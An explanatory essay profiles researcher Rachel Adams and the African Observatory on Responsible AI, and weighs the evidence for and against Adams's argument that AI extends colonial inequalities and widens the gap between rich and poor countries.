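# Rachel Adams, the African Observatory on Responsible AI, and the case that AI deepens global inequality

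## Rachel Adams and the organisations Adams leads

Rachel Adams is a researcher in human rights and AI policy, and the chief executive of the Global Center on AI Governance, a think tank in Cape Town, South Africa. The Center runs the African Observatory on Responsible AI, a research, training and policy project that opened in Cape Town in 2022. It also produces the Global Index on Responsible AI, which measures country by country whether governments protect human rights in the use of AI. In *The New Empire of AI* (Polity, 2024), Adams argues that AI builds on inequalities that colonial rule left behind and is set to widen them. Some booksellers wrongly credit the book to another Rachel Adams, a literary scholar at Columbia University.

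Adams also works on policies meant to address this inequality. According to *Rachel Adams*, a profile by AI4D, the aid programme that funds the Observatory, Adams advises UNESCO, the UN and the Gates Foundation, and was a lead drafter of the African Union's continental AI strategy. The soundness of the argument therefore matters to officials who write AI policy as well as to scholars.

Adams uses the term *majority world* for the countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and elsewhere in which most people live. Other writers call roughly the same countries the Global South or the global majority. "Majority world" is based on population rather than the economic ranking implied by "developing world", and it emphasises that rules written in a few rich countries are written by a minority.

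The *AI divide* is the gap between countries that build AI and profit from it and countries that supply its inputs or use it on others' terms. It is broader than the older "digital divide", which concerns who has a device and a connection. A country could put a chatbot on every phone and still be on the losing side of the AI divide if foreign companies owned the models and kept the revenue. The divide is also political. In *Launch of a New Center on Equitable AI Governance* (2024), the Global Center on AI Governance's announcement of its own opening, Adams said that people and governments across the majority world lack equal power "to set the terms of the debate on AI".

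### From human rights to AI policy

Adams came to AI from law and philosophy. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025) lists degrees in English literature, international human rights law and philosophy, and a doctorate that became the book *Transparency: New Trajectories in Law* (2020). A second book followed in 2021, according to the University of Cape Town's *Dr Rachel Adams*: *Human Rights and the Fourth Industrial Revolution in South Africa*. (The "fourth industrial revolution" is a common label for the spread of AI, robotics and connected devices.)

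In this period Adams worked at the Human Sciences Research Council (HSRC), South Africa's public research body for the social sciences, in a department called Developmental, Capable and Ethical State. From September to December 2021, the HSRC led a course on AI for government officials from Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, South Africa, Uganda and the Indian state of Telangana. Adams and Mark Gaffley, now a colleague at the Center, helped devise the course.

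Adams also worked at Research ICT Africa, a think tank on digital policy. *Rachel Adams*, an undated copy of an author profile from the news site The Conversation, gives the job title there as Director of AI and Global Programmes. The Center followed in early 2024. Since January 2026 Adams has held a second senior post, as Research Professor and Executive Director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge. Cambridge's notice of the appointment, *Dr Rachel Adams*, from the Institute for Technology and Humanity, still describes Adams as founder and chief executive of the Center.

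### How the Observatory began

The Observatory launched publicly at a meeting in Cape Town from 29 March to 1 April 2022, which Research ICT Africa's *Launching the Africa-Asia Policy Maker Network on responsible AI* describes. The meeting's main purpose was to turn the officials who had taken the HSRC course into a lasting network, and it was part of a programme that the German development agency GIZ ran for the German government. On the second day, AI researchers from across Africa joined the officials to work out priorities for research and policy, in sessions that served as the launch.

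Inequality was already a theme of the meeting, though mostly in the older sense of access. At the opening dinner, Alison Gillwald, the executive director of Research ICT Africa, and Geci Karuri-Sebina of the University of the Witwatersrand discussed unequal access to the digital services that AI depends on. They argued that AI governance has to start from digital policy, education and access. Later sessions came closer to the AI divide, as participants asked how African governments could regulate foreign technology monopolies and how local data businesses could get cloud computing.

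Research ICT Africa hosted the new Observatory with money from AI4D (Artificial Intelligence for Development). Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a public body that funds research in poorer countries, launched the programme in December 2020 with Sida, the Swedish aid agency. IDRC's *Meet the AI4D Africa partners leading policy research* puts the programme's budget at 20 million Canadian dollars over four years. In the first year, IDRC chose African partners for policy research through open calls, with grants of between 300,000 and 1.2 million Canadian dollars. Research ICT Africa won two of the roles, as a policy think tank for Southern Africa and as host of the Observatory. Some work on the Observatory seems to have begun before its launch, since its first project report covers 2021 to 2023.

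AI4D's *African Observatory on Responsible AI*, the programme's original page on the project, lists three research priorities:

- the effects of AI on race, gender and ethnicity
- its effects on democracy, and elections in particular
- laws to secure public integrity and hold companies to account

The page has no separate heading for economic inequality between countries. However, the project was to study AI governance in relation to Africa's "colonial memory", according to the Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory that carries the Observatory's founding statement.

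The HSRC's role is less clear. Besides running the course that led up to the launch, it had its own Observatory project. HSRC's *African Observatory on responsible AI* names IDRC as the funder, Adams as project leader, and Neo Mohlabane and Tanya Shanker as team members. A second entry, HSRC's *African Observatory on Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AORAI)*, names Carolina Roscigno and Paul Plantinga as leaders. Neither entry has a date. The most likely explanation is that the HSRC shared the work with Research ICT Africa, and that others took over the HSRC's share when Adams moved on. The HSRC remains a partner. According to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Our Projects*, the HSRC included the Center's questions about AI in its national survey of social attitudes.

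### The move to the Center

The Observatory moved from Research ICT Africa to the Global Center on AI Governance between late 2023 and May 2024. Research ICT Africa was still posting news under the Observatory's name in the last quarter of 2023. Adams and Fola Adeleke, a lawyer who works on data protection and corporate accountability, set up the Center in early 2024. The Connected Life Summit's *Dr. Rachel Adams*, a speaker's biography from an Oxford conference, gives the year as 2023, but the founders' own date is more reliable. The Center announced its launch on 16 May 2024 and said it would house both the Observatory and the Global Index. The next day, the Center's *Newsroom* carried an item headed "A New Home for the African Observatory", and on 15 July another item announced a major grant to the project.

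The core of the team moved too. Adams, Adeleke, Gaffley and Samuel Segun, who wrote the Observatory's report on its first years, all now work at the Center. A newer AI4D page, also titled *African Observatory on Responsible AI*, still lists Research ICT Africa as the host, but this is probably out of date, because AI4D's profiles of Adams and Adeleke place both at the Center. According to the same page, the project now aims to explore the opportunities and harms of AI "with respect to inequality in Africa", a subject the original list of priorities only touched on.

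Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) has replaced Sida as a funder of AI4D, which IDRC now describes as a five-year partnership with the FCDO. IDRC and the FCDO fund the Observatory today. When the Center opened, it also named the American aid agency USAID as a backer, but neither of its annual reports lists USAID as a funder. An African project on inequality between nations therefore depends on public money from two rich countries, one of which, Britain, once ruled much of the continent. This leaves the Observatory itself exposed to decisions made elsewhere, though it is not evidence that the funders steer the findings.

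### Who holds which role

Biographies describe Adams as "founder", "executive director", "project leader" and "principal investigator", sometimes for different jobs and sometimes for the same job at different times.

| Role | Holder | When | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project leader of the Observatory, under Research ICT Africa | Adams | First phase, from about 2021 | IDRC |
| Principal investigators of the Observatory's second phase | Adams and Adeleke | Probably from the 2024 grant | AI4D |
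| Head of the Observatory within the Center | Adeleke | By 2025 | Global Center on AI Governance |
| Chief executive and co-founder of the Center | Adams | Since early 2024 | Global Center on AI Governance |
| Executive director and co-founder of the Center | Adeleke | By 2025 | Global Center on AI Governance |
| Executive director of the Leverhulme Centre, Cambridge | Adams | Since January 2026 | Institute for Technology and Humanity |

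Much of the confusion comes from the title "executive director", which Adeleke holds at the Center and Adams holds at Cambridge. "Founder" is used more loosely. Adams is often named as founder without Adeleke, but both signed the founders' note in the first annual report, which describes them as starting out together.

A principal investigator answers to the funder for a research grant, and a grant can have more than one. This explains why AI4D's *Fola Adeleke* gives Adeleke the title without mentioning Adams, while the programme's profile of Adams names both.

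The Observatory's leadership has changed. The University of Cape Town's biography, written before *The New Empire of AI* came out, says Adams leads both the Observatory and the Global Index. *Ms. Rachel Adams*, a later biography from the UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), describes Adams as "having led" them. The Center's first annual report and MDR Strategy's *AI in Regulation Conference 2026*, a conference programme from February 2026, both name Adeleke as the Observatory's leader. Adams therefore built up the Observatory and led it through its first phase, then handed its direction to Adeleke at some point in 2024 or 2025. Adams now holds the top post in the organisation around the Observatory, sits on that organisation's board, and shares responsibility to the funders.

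People other than Adams lead most of the studies. According to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026), Leah Junck, the head of research, led the Observatory's study of what South Africans know and think about AI, based on 3,095 interviews. Segun, a senior researcher, led a paper with many authors on AI safety in Africa and edits the Center's online magazine. Selamawit Engida Abdella, a researcher, developed its free online course. A finding from the Observatory is therefore not necessarily Adams's own view, and it can count as separate evidence for or against the book's argument, though the Observatory is not a disinterested party.

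### The Center in 2026

According to its 2025/26 report, the Center has a small team of 13, who produced more than 45 publications and spoke at more than 70 events between March 2025 and February 2026. It also worked with over 150 outside researchers, who gathered and checked evidence for the second edition of the Global Index. IDRC and the FCDO fund the Center's two flagship projects, the Observatory and the Global Index. They also fund the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, which the Center runs jointly with the University of Cape Town. Adams leads the Hub with Jonathan Shock.

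The board's three directors are Adams, Adeleke and Crain Soudien, an emeritus professor of education at the University of Cape Town. The Center added an international advisory board during 2025/26. Its members include Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a philosopher who chaired the group that drafted UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, and Ololade Shyllon, a director of privacy policy at Meta.

Meta is also a client. It commissioned a study of the state of AI in Africa in the Center's first year and a report on aligning AI rules across Africa, the Middle East and Turkey in its second. Google commissioned projects on data protection and AI regulation. The Center has also received money from the Gates Foundation, GIZ and Luminate, a philanthropic funder. In the same 2025/26 report, Adams writes that the future of AI cannot be left to those with the greatest technological power. There is some tension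 between this view and paid policy work for two of the largest technology companies, even if the flagship projects are publicly funded.

According to the first annual report, the Center's mission is to "reduce global inequalities exacerbated by AI". The Global Center on AI Governance's *Insights led, impact driven* describes the mission more modestly, as using local insights to make AI governance more equitable. One can want African governments to have a larger say over AI without believing that AI makes the world less equal, because a say is worth having either way. The annual report's wording, however, assumes that AI widens inequality, which is the claim Adams's book sets out to establish.

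## The argument that AI continues the order of empire

In *The New Empire of AI*, Adams (2024) argues that AI grew out of an unequal world order and, on its present course, will entrench that order. The first chapter covers AI's role in the struggle for power between states, and the second covers the economics of the AI divide. Later chapters include "The Material World of AI", "The New Division of Labour" and "One Language to Rule Them All", and the last, "The Way Out", discusses remedies.

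### What Adams means by empire

Adams uses "empire" to mean a world order in which a few powers draw wealth from others and set the terms on which they live, with or without formal colonies. *The Global Empire of AI* (2025), UCT EthicsLab's account of the book's launch, reports that Adams regards the empire of AI as a mixture of old and new. EthicsLab is a research group at the University of Cape Town, and Adams is an honorary associate there. As in earlier empires, resources and labour are taken from poorer countries, and states and private companies work together. Companies justify this by promising that AI will do good, much as colonial governments spoke of a civilising mission. But control no longer requires conquest, because it now works through data, computation and digital infrastructure, and it reaches into people's everyday decisions.

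This argument contains two claims that need different evidence, and Adams makes both. The first is that colonial rule made some countries rich and others poor, and that today's AI divide follows from that. The second is that AI companies and the states behind them treat poorer countries much as colonial powers did. The notes to an interview on the podcast Conflict Tipping state that AI's inequalities have "roots in colonialism", which is a causal claim, and that its supply chains "echo" older patterns of extraction, which is a comparison.

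Either claim could be true without the other. A former colony might lack data centres because of its colonial history even if every AI company treated it fairly, and a company could exploit workers in a country that was never colonised.

The causal claim is plausible, since colonial rule affected wealth, universities and electricity grids, which take generations to build. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because the United States, Singapore and South Korea all spent time under foreign rule and are now strong in AI or in the chips and data centres it needs. A full account would have to explain which kinds of colonial rule left countries unable to compete, and how.

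### From Davos to a race for leadership

Adams says AI became a goal of governments in January 2016, when Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, opened its annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland, by announcing a "Fourth Industrial Revolution" with AI at its centre. Until then, in her account, AI was a specialist field of computer science and a little-noticed tool of big technology companies. From 2017 governments published many policies on AI's benefits, and Germany, France, the UK, the US, China, Japan and Italy began to invest heavily in it.

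Adams objects to how politicians and companies in these years presented AI as a gift to all humanity. This presentation hid the profit motive of the companies developing it, such as Amazon, Alphabet and Alibaba. It let people assume that countries seeing no benefit would eventually see one. It also left out the risk that countries unable to keep up would lose influence as well as income.

Davos probably mattered less than this account implies. Machine learning had been improving quickly for several years, and in March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, before a huge audience in East Asia. Governments would likely have taken up AI without Schwab. Davos may better explain the form the policies took and why countries with little AI industry of their own felt they had to have one.

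The race for leadership is easier to document. In a 2021 article, *Can artificial intelligence be decolonized?*, Adams noted that the UK, Denmark, Germany, Finland, Italy and Japan had all said in policy papers that they aimed to lead the world in AI, while the US and China intended to stay ahead. South Africa hoped to become "a" leader. Adams also acknowledged that there had been an earlier AI arms race, which is another reason not to give 2016 too much weight.

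Adams argues that as states compete, they adopt protectionist policies that harm people outside the leading countries. According to UCT EthicsLab, she also connects warnings that AI could threaten human existence with the efforts of the US and China to control the technology. That may describe how governments use such warnings, but it isn't evidence for or against the warnings themselves.

The AI race supports the claim that the AI order resembles empire, since European powers also competed for position at the expense of weaker countries, but it gives little support to the claim that empire caused the AI order.

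### The South African example

Cyril Ramaphosa, then South Africa's deputy president, attended the 2016 Davos meeting and came home intending to make Schwab's idea of the Fourth Industrial Revolution (4IR) part of national policy. Some months later, Adams was in a boardroom where a chief executive asked a group of social scientists, "Who can tell me what AI and the 4IR are?" To many of them, AI seemed remote from their immediate concerns of food, housing and violence against women. After becoming president in 2018, Ramaphosa called for nominations to a commission that would plan the country's response, in the hope of inclusive economic growth. Since then, Adams writes, South Africa's Gini coefficient has risen, and the technological revolution has so far "failed in its promise".

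The Gini coefficient measures inequality within a country. It runs from 0, where everyone has the same income, to 1, where one person has all the income, according to Africa Check's *What was South Africa’s gini coefficient in 2020?*. It equals the average income gap between two people picked at random, divided by twice the average income. South Africa's figure for 2018 was 0.67, the highest in the World Bank's database at the time. This figure was based on consumption, so the average gap in consumption between two South Africans was about 1.3 times the national average.

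Adams's claim was hard to support when the book came out in November 2024. According to the World Bank, the coefficient fell slightly from 0.68 in 2008 to 0.67 in 2018, the year Adams's comparison starts. In an April 2023 brief, the World Bank (2023) still relied on an official household survey from 2014/15. Stats SA, the national statistics agency, normally runs such surveys every three to five years but had lacked the money, according to its *Income and Expenditure Survey 2022-2023*.

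Results from the next survey were published in 2025. Stats SA now publishes comparable Gini coefficients for both income and spending for 2006, 2009, 2011, 2015 and 2023. Any official comparison therefore has to start three years before the commission and include the pandemic.

Spending figures suggest that inequality in South Africa has changed little or risen slightly since the mid-2010s. Makgetla (2025), in *Closing inequality gaps by class stalls though improves by race*, reports that the poorest 60% of households accounted for 24% of spending in 2014 and 23% in 2022, while the share of the richest 10% rose from 38% to over 40%. Makgetla also found that gaps between racial groups had narrowed. Poverty, by contrast, fell. According to Stats SA's *Poverty Trends in South Africa* (2025), 37.9% of people were below its lower-bound poverty line in 2023, down 19.6 percentage points since 2006.

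None of these figures covers only the years after 2018. The Herald's *SA's top 10% hold 86% of wealth, report finds* (2025) notes that the latest survey was the first in which interviewers used computers instead of paper questionnaires. The new method could account for part of any small change.

Even if the Gini coefficient did rise after 2018, the rise would be very weak evidence about the effects of AI. Most of the period came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when few South African firms or households used AI in ways that could affect a national statistic. Unemployment, power cuts and the pandemic are more likely causes. The rise would be equally consistent with the view that South Africa adopted too little AI to get the growth Ramaphosa wanted. A national Gini coefficient also measures inequality within one country, whereas the AI divide is between countries, so South Africa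 could fall far behind the United States without any change in its own coefficient. Adams claims only that the promised inclusive growth has not come, which is fair.

### Rules, borders and language

Adams holds that global inequality depends on influence over global decisions as well as on money. *Artificial intelligence, digital colonialism, and the implications for Africa’s future development* (Salami, 2024) offers evidence for this, citing a 2019 survey of AI ethics guidelines from around the world in which Africa and other poorer regions had little part. Adams's 2021 article goes further and criticises AI ethics itself as "a colonial rationality". The worry is roughly that a few countries present their own principles as universal. African influence has grown since, with Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem's work at UNESCO and the African Union's own AI strategy. Influence over the design of the models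 is harder to gain than influence over principles, and it remains much more unequal.

Adams next considers the people whom the leading states keep out. Governments use AI at their borders to decide who may enter, and Adams calls AI "a technology of race" because, in this use, it produces racial differences as well as reflecting them. Part of the problem is error. Salami cites a 2018 study in which the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial face-analysis systems made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. A border post using such a system would wrongly stop more Black travellers. Better training data can reduce these errors, but even a perfectly accurate system could help a government turn away people from poor countries.

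Biometric identification, which recognises people by their faces, fingerprints or other bodily features, also has a colonial history. Adams's 2021 article draws on the historian Keith Breckenridge, who traced South Africa's use of biometrics to the tools that colonial and apartheid governments used to monitor the movements of Black South Africans. This is better evidence of cause than most of the evidence for the argument, because Breckenridge follows one practice through successive governments of one country. It explains less about face recognition at European or American airports, where other governments built the systems for other reasons.

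The last step in the argument concerns language. Developers train generative AI mostly on English text. As a result, Adams writes in *AI Is Bad News for the Global South*, its output for people outside the West is often "useless, inaccurate, and biased". Developers in poorer countries then have to retrain models on local data, which Adams says takes at least twice the effort. A causal link to empire is plausible, since British rule made English a language of government and schooling in much of Africa. But English also dominates the training data because of the size of the American internet, which owes little to colonial rule in Africa.

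Adams also has a broader concern about whose knowledge and values AI spreads. A model could write perfect isiZulu and still give advice that assumed an American household, an American legal system and American ideas of success. Better translation would solve the practical problem but not this one. To establish the broader claim, researchers would have to compare the values in a model's answers with those of its users, because counting errors in each language would not measure this.

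### Earlier versions of the idea

Many of these themes appear in Adams's 2021 article, written in response to calls to "decolonise" AI. In it, Adams drew on decolonial theory, which holds that colonial ways of ranking people and knowledge outlived colonial government. Adams mainly criticised AI ethics and practices that divide people by race. The book adds a much larger argument about economics and relations between states.

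Mohamed, Png and Isaac had already proposed, in *Decolonial AI* (2020), using the same theory to anticipate the harm that AI might do to vulnerable peoples. Salami applies three of their categories to Africa. Algorithmic oppression covers biased systems, such as software that flags African languages as toxic. Algorithmic exploitation covers powerful outsiders profiting from weaker groups. Algorithmic dispossession covers the shift of control to a few centres, as when African countries have little say in digital policy. In one of Salami's examples, the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica developed its tools on elections in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017, intending to use them later in the US and UK.

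Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias coined a related term, "data colonialism". They argue that companies now appropriate the data of daily life as colonisers once appropriated land. They compare the terms and conditions that people accept online to the *Requerimiento*, a demand for submission that Spanish conquerors read aloud in a language their listeners did not know. In their theory, the colonised include anyone with a phone, whether they live in Ohio or Lagos. Adams is concerned with the gap between countries, which makes her comparison with historical empires closer.

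Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) is a different book, a reported account of OpenAI and the wider industry. In *Decolonizing the Future*, a Tech Policy Press interview with Hao, the host describes empire as the "metaphor" through which Hao understands AI. Adams needs empire to be more than a metaphor because she treats it as a cause.

### The dispute over the comparison

Adams's book has drawn few independent reviews. Its publisher's page carries praise from the novelist Chen Qiufan, the computer scientist Vukosi Marivate and the researcher Urvashi Aneja, but publishers choose such endorsements to sell books. The page also quotes The Parliament Magazine, which covers European politics, on AI as "a new empire in the making". More searching criticism addresses the general idea that AI is an empire, and much of it comes from Quinn Slobodian, a historian at Boston University, in *Digital Bandung*,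 published in The Ideas Letter. Slobodian mentions Adams only in a list of writers and argues mainly with Couldry and Mejias, and with Hao, but some of his objections also apply to Adams.

Slobodian thinks these writers use the word "empire" too loosely. Historians generally define an empire as a large, expanding state that rules diverse peoples through hierarchy and layers of authority. Technology companies don't govern territory, and poor countries had to worry about the power of foreign corporations long before AI. Slobodian thinks calling this power an empire may rouse people to action but "adds little analytically".

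Writers who share Adams's view accept that the methods of empire have changed. In MIT Technology Review's *Artificial intelligence is creating a new colonial world order* (2022), Hao grants that the AI industry does not use mass slavery, but argues that it has found new ways to exploit cheap labour. The cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane, quoted in Data & Society's *Democratizing AI for the Global Majority*, argues that control comes through digital infrastructure rather than "brute physical force". Adams's definition does not require colonies, so it also allows for this change in methods.

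The reply works, but it broadens the meaning of empire. If an empire is any order in which a few powers profit and set the terms, then the markets for aircraft and medicines may be empires too. Adams would have to show that dependence on foreign AI is deeper than dependence on foreign aircraft. She could argue this on the grounds that AI can affect what people read, whom employers hire and how officials decide. But that argument rests on what AI does, and the colonial comparison adds little to it.

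Slobodian also argues that talk of empire understates local choice. Real empires relied on local intermediaries, often called compradors, who traded or governed on the empire's behalf and gained from doing so. Colonial trade was unequal but still an exchange, and users of digital services likewise get things they want. Adams's own example partly supports the objection, because Ramaphosa took up Schwab's idea and set up a commission to pursue it.

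The usual answer is that these choices are real but constrained. Adams describes South Africa as under pressure to catch up with the world. Salami cites Kenya, where the Chinese company Huawei helped install the 4G mobile network, bringing the country both a useful service and a long-term dependence. Yet governments have some room to act. By Salami's count, 36 of Africa's 54 countries had data protection laws in 2023, and 26 of those had an authority to enforce them. The 18 countries that had no such laws could have passed them without any data centres or chips of their own. Slobodian's point is strongest here, because blaming outsiders for everything gives African voters no reason to demand more of their own governments.

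China's history counts against a simple version of the causal claim, because past subjection did not fix its place in the AI economy. Foreign powers forced unequal treaties on it in the nineteenth century, and Japan occupied much of it in the twentieth. Yet, as Slobodian points out, China has built its own hardware, software and apps, except for the most advanced AI chips. It did so partly by shutting out American services, with a system of censorship that few critics of digital empire would want to copy.

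The claim of likeness fits China better. Adams describes the country as a new global power at the centre of the AI race, so the book does not describe a contest between the West and everyone else. The two claims might fit together in Nairobi. A reviewer in Positions Politics, discussing a study of Chinese technology firms there, argues that their business builds on inequalities left by British rule, including those from the city's colonial planning. On this reading, Chinese companies now profit from conditions that Britain created, even though China never colonised Kenya.

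## How AI is said to widen the gap between rich and poor countries

Adams also makes an economic case that does not depend on colonial history. In a December 2024 essay for the magazine Foreign Policy, Adams argued that countries that build AI, or can readily use it in industry, will grow faster while the rest fall further behind. Taken together, the essay and Adams's other writing give four reasons:

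- Building AI costs so much that a few firms and countries take most of the profit.
- Poorer countries adopt AI late because they lack electricity, internet access and compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power that AI runs on.
- They supply minerals and bear environmental costs while other countries earn the larger returns.
- They get low-paid data work, such as labelling images for training, while automation threatens the outsourced office jobs they had hoped to win.

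### Falling behind and losing out

The main forecast the essay cites is a 2017 prediction by the consultancy PwC that AI would add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030. Adams notes that 84% of this would go to China, North America and Europe, and 8% to a group that combines Africa with Oceania and the poorer Asian markets. But the three leading regions already produced about two-thirds of world output, so the forecast implies that the percentage increase in output from AI would be roughly two and a half times as large there as in the rest of the world. PwC expected China, then a middle-income country, to gain the most, about $7 trillion. Under this forecast, AI would narrow the gap between China and the United States while widening others.

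A country can fall behind without becoming poorer. Suppose average income is $50,000 in one country and $2,000 in another, and only AI changes either figure, raising the first by 1.5% a year and the second by 0.3%. After ten years the incomes are about $58,000 and $2,060. Both have grown, but the richer country's income has gone from 25 times the poorer country's to about 28 times. AI would harm the poorer country in absolute terms only if it left income there lower than it would have been without AI, for instance because a large export industry lost its customers.

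In her essay, Adams says that poorer countries will be left behind, which is a claim about their position relative to rich countries. She also warns that automation threatens their capacity to prosper, which suggests an absolute loss. Late adoption of AI can widen the gap on its own, but an absolute loss requires something more, such as lost jobs or polluted land.

### The cost of building AI

A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre requires $38 billion in up-front spending, according to *The finances of AI* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the industry. That is more than twice Rwanda's annual output. *Our latest work*, a running list of the group's findings, estimates that Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

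Few countries can compete at these prices. According to the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025), high-income countries have 17% of the world's people but produced 87% of notable AI models. They have 86% of AI start-ups and attract 91% of the venture capital. In another World Bank report, the United States alone accounts for 62% of notable models, and the only middle-income countries listed are China (13%), India (0.2%) and Argentina (0.1%).

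These figures measure models and investment, but Adams's claim is about profit, and a company can attract billions from investors while losing money. Revenue is better evidence, and it is also concentrated. In May 2026, Epoch AI put revenue per employee at about $14 million for Anthropic and $6.5 million for OpenAI, higher than at any technology company on the Forbes Global 2000 list of the world's largest public companies.

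The main objection is that AI quickly becomes cheap to use. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. They estimate that this cost fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. Other methods give very different rates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates ranging from about threefold a year on one mathematics test to a thousandfold for some levels of performance.

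Users can also avoid paying the leading companies by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best ones that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the strongest models by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. The World Bank therefore argues that most developing countries may not need to build foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which other products rest, and can adapt existing ones instead.

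Cheap models weaken Adams's argument about who can use AI more than the argument about who earns money from it. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given performance level falls by 66% a quarter when that level is new, and by 32% a quarter two years later. They suggest this may be because a company can charge a premium only until competitors catch up. If so, a company has to keep building better models to keep charging it, which favours those with billions to spend. Production therefore remains concentrated even as much of the benefit passes to users elsewhere. Those users can keep the open models they have downloaded, but they depend on the developers, mostly American and Chinese companies, to release new ones.

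### Late adoption

Adams writes in her essay that only 25% of people in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable internet access and that African women are 32% less likely than men to use mobile internet. The first figure probably measures use rather than reliability, because it matches the share of the region's people who used mobile internet at the end of 2022, as reported by GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association. GSMA also reported that more than half the region's people lived within range of mobile broadband but did not use it. Cheaper phones and data, or lessons in using them, would help these people more than new data centres.

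Adams discussed computing power in *AI in Africa*, a September 2025 article in The Conversation. According to the article, Africa has less than 1% of the world's data-centre capacity, and only about 5% of its AI talent has the resources for advanced research. It also reports that 32 countries host specialised AI data centres and that the US and China account for over 90% of these centres. The last two figures seem to come from University of Oxford researchers, whose work The New York Times reported in June 2025. In that report, the 90% referred to who operated the centres: American and Chinese companies ran more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI, regardless of location.

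World Bank figures for June 2025 show a similar geographic pattern. High-income countries had 77% of capacity in co-location data centres, where companies rent space for their own machines. Upper-middle-income countries had 18%, leaving about 5% for all poorer countries, including India. However, a shop in Accra can use a chatbot that runs in Ireland, so a shortage of local data centres mainly affects researchers who train models and governments that want to keep sensitive data at home.

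Economists have tried to estimate how much uneven adoption would matter. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, used a model of the world economy built at the International Monetary Fund (IMF). They start with an assumed productivity gain for a benchmark country and scale it for other countries by three factors:

- *Exposure* is the share of workers in jobs that overlap heavily with what AI can do.
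- *Preparedness* is an index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation.
- *Access* is 1 where a country can freely obtain AI technology and lower where it cannot.

The model multiplies preparedness, exposure and access. Preparedness is 0.77 in the United States and 0.35 in low-income countries. In sectors that trade little across borders, such as education and health care, exposure is 0.67 and 0.47, respectively. With full access, a low-income country's productivity gain in those sectors is (0.35 × 0.47) ÷ (0.77 × 0.67), or about a third of the American gain.

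| Gain in output after ten years | High productivity growth | Low productivity growth |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |

Every group gains, and even with high productivity growth, the ratio of American output to low-income countries' output rises by only about 2.6% (1.054 ÷ 1.027), much less than in the invented example. If poorer countries other than China have only half the access, the American gain is more than three times that of low-income countries. Better preparation narrows the differences but does not remove them.

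The equation in the IMF model assumes that poor preparation holds countries back, so the model can't test whether it does. It is useful for estimating how large the effect would be. The model also leaves out unemployment, so it can't capture the harm from mass layoffs in an outsourcing industry.

Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, used data from 56 economies and 16 industries. They found that generative AI favours knowledge-intensive industries and that the growth effects are larger in better-prepared countries. Comparing industries helps separate the effect of AI from a country's general economic performance, but it measures relative growth and can't by itself show the effect on a whole economy. The OECD paper *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025) also warns that poorer countries may gain less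 because they have fewer knowledge-intensive services.

Adams makes a similar point about farming, Africa's largest sector, which the consultancy McKinsey expected to benefit least from generative AI. She acknowledges that McKinsey's estimates were early, and mentions a researcher in Tanzania who is building an app to advise farmers on crop diseases and prices. Such projects are still small, as she says, but they show why today's mix of jobs may be a poor predictor of future gains from AI.

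Poorer countries might also gain more from a given tool because teachers and doctors are scarcer there. In a randomised trial in Nigeria that the World Bank published in 2025, secondary-school pupils used a chatbot in after-school sessions for six weeks. They scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on the final test than pupils outside the programme, a large effect for a school intervention. But teachers guided the sessions and the comparison group got no extra lessons, so the chatbot may not account for the whole gain. The programme also needed computers, electricity and an internet connection, which Adams says many places lack.

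The Center has studied these possibilities too. Its annual report lists a Gates Foundation project on generative AI in low- and middle-income countries, which probably led to the review *Mapping the potential and limitations of using generative AI technologies*. The review draws on the experience of researchers in those countries who already use generative AI. It finds considerable potential to speed up progress on some of the UN's development goals, but also considerable obstacles to building locally adapted tools. Adams is less hopeful in her essay, where she calls AI's achievements against poverty meagre. But researchers who have chosen to work with AI are likely to see its promise, and their experience can't show whether national incomes will converge.

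How much AI helps a country depends a lot on what else the country lacks. For example, a chatbot that diagnoses malaria correctly does little good in a clinic without medicine. Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) examines this question.

Optimists reply that poor countries can leapfrog, or skip a stage of development, as many did when they adopted mobile phones without first building landline networks. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) accepts that AI opens opportunities but fears a repeat of the nineteenth century. UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* says that the world's regions had almost no income gap in 1800, but that the industrial powers were far ahead by 1900.

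AI has spread much faster than steam power did. It reached 1.2 billion users in three years, and nearly 70% of them live in developing countries, according to UNDP. Since those countries have more than four-fifths of the world's people, a person in a rich country is still roughly twice as likely to use AI. In many of the poorest countries, usage is close to 5%, compared with two in three people in some rich countries. The evidence for late adoption is therefore strong for the poorest countries and weaker for the majority world as a whole.

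### Minerals and environmental costs

Before ChatGPT appeared, Adams (2022) argued in *AI in Africa* that the continent is central to the early stages of AI production, while foreign AI products dominate its markets. On this account, miners in poorer countries dig up the metals that electronics need, companies elsewhere turn them into far more valuable chips and services, and the pollution stays near the mines.

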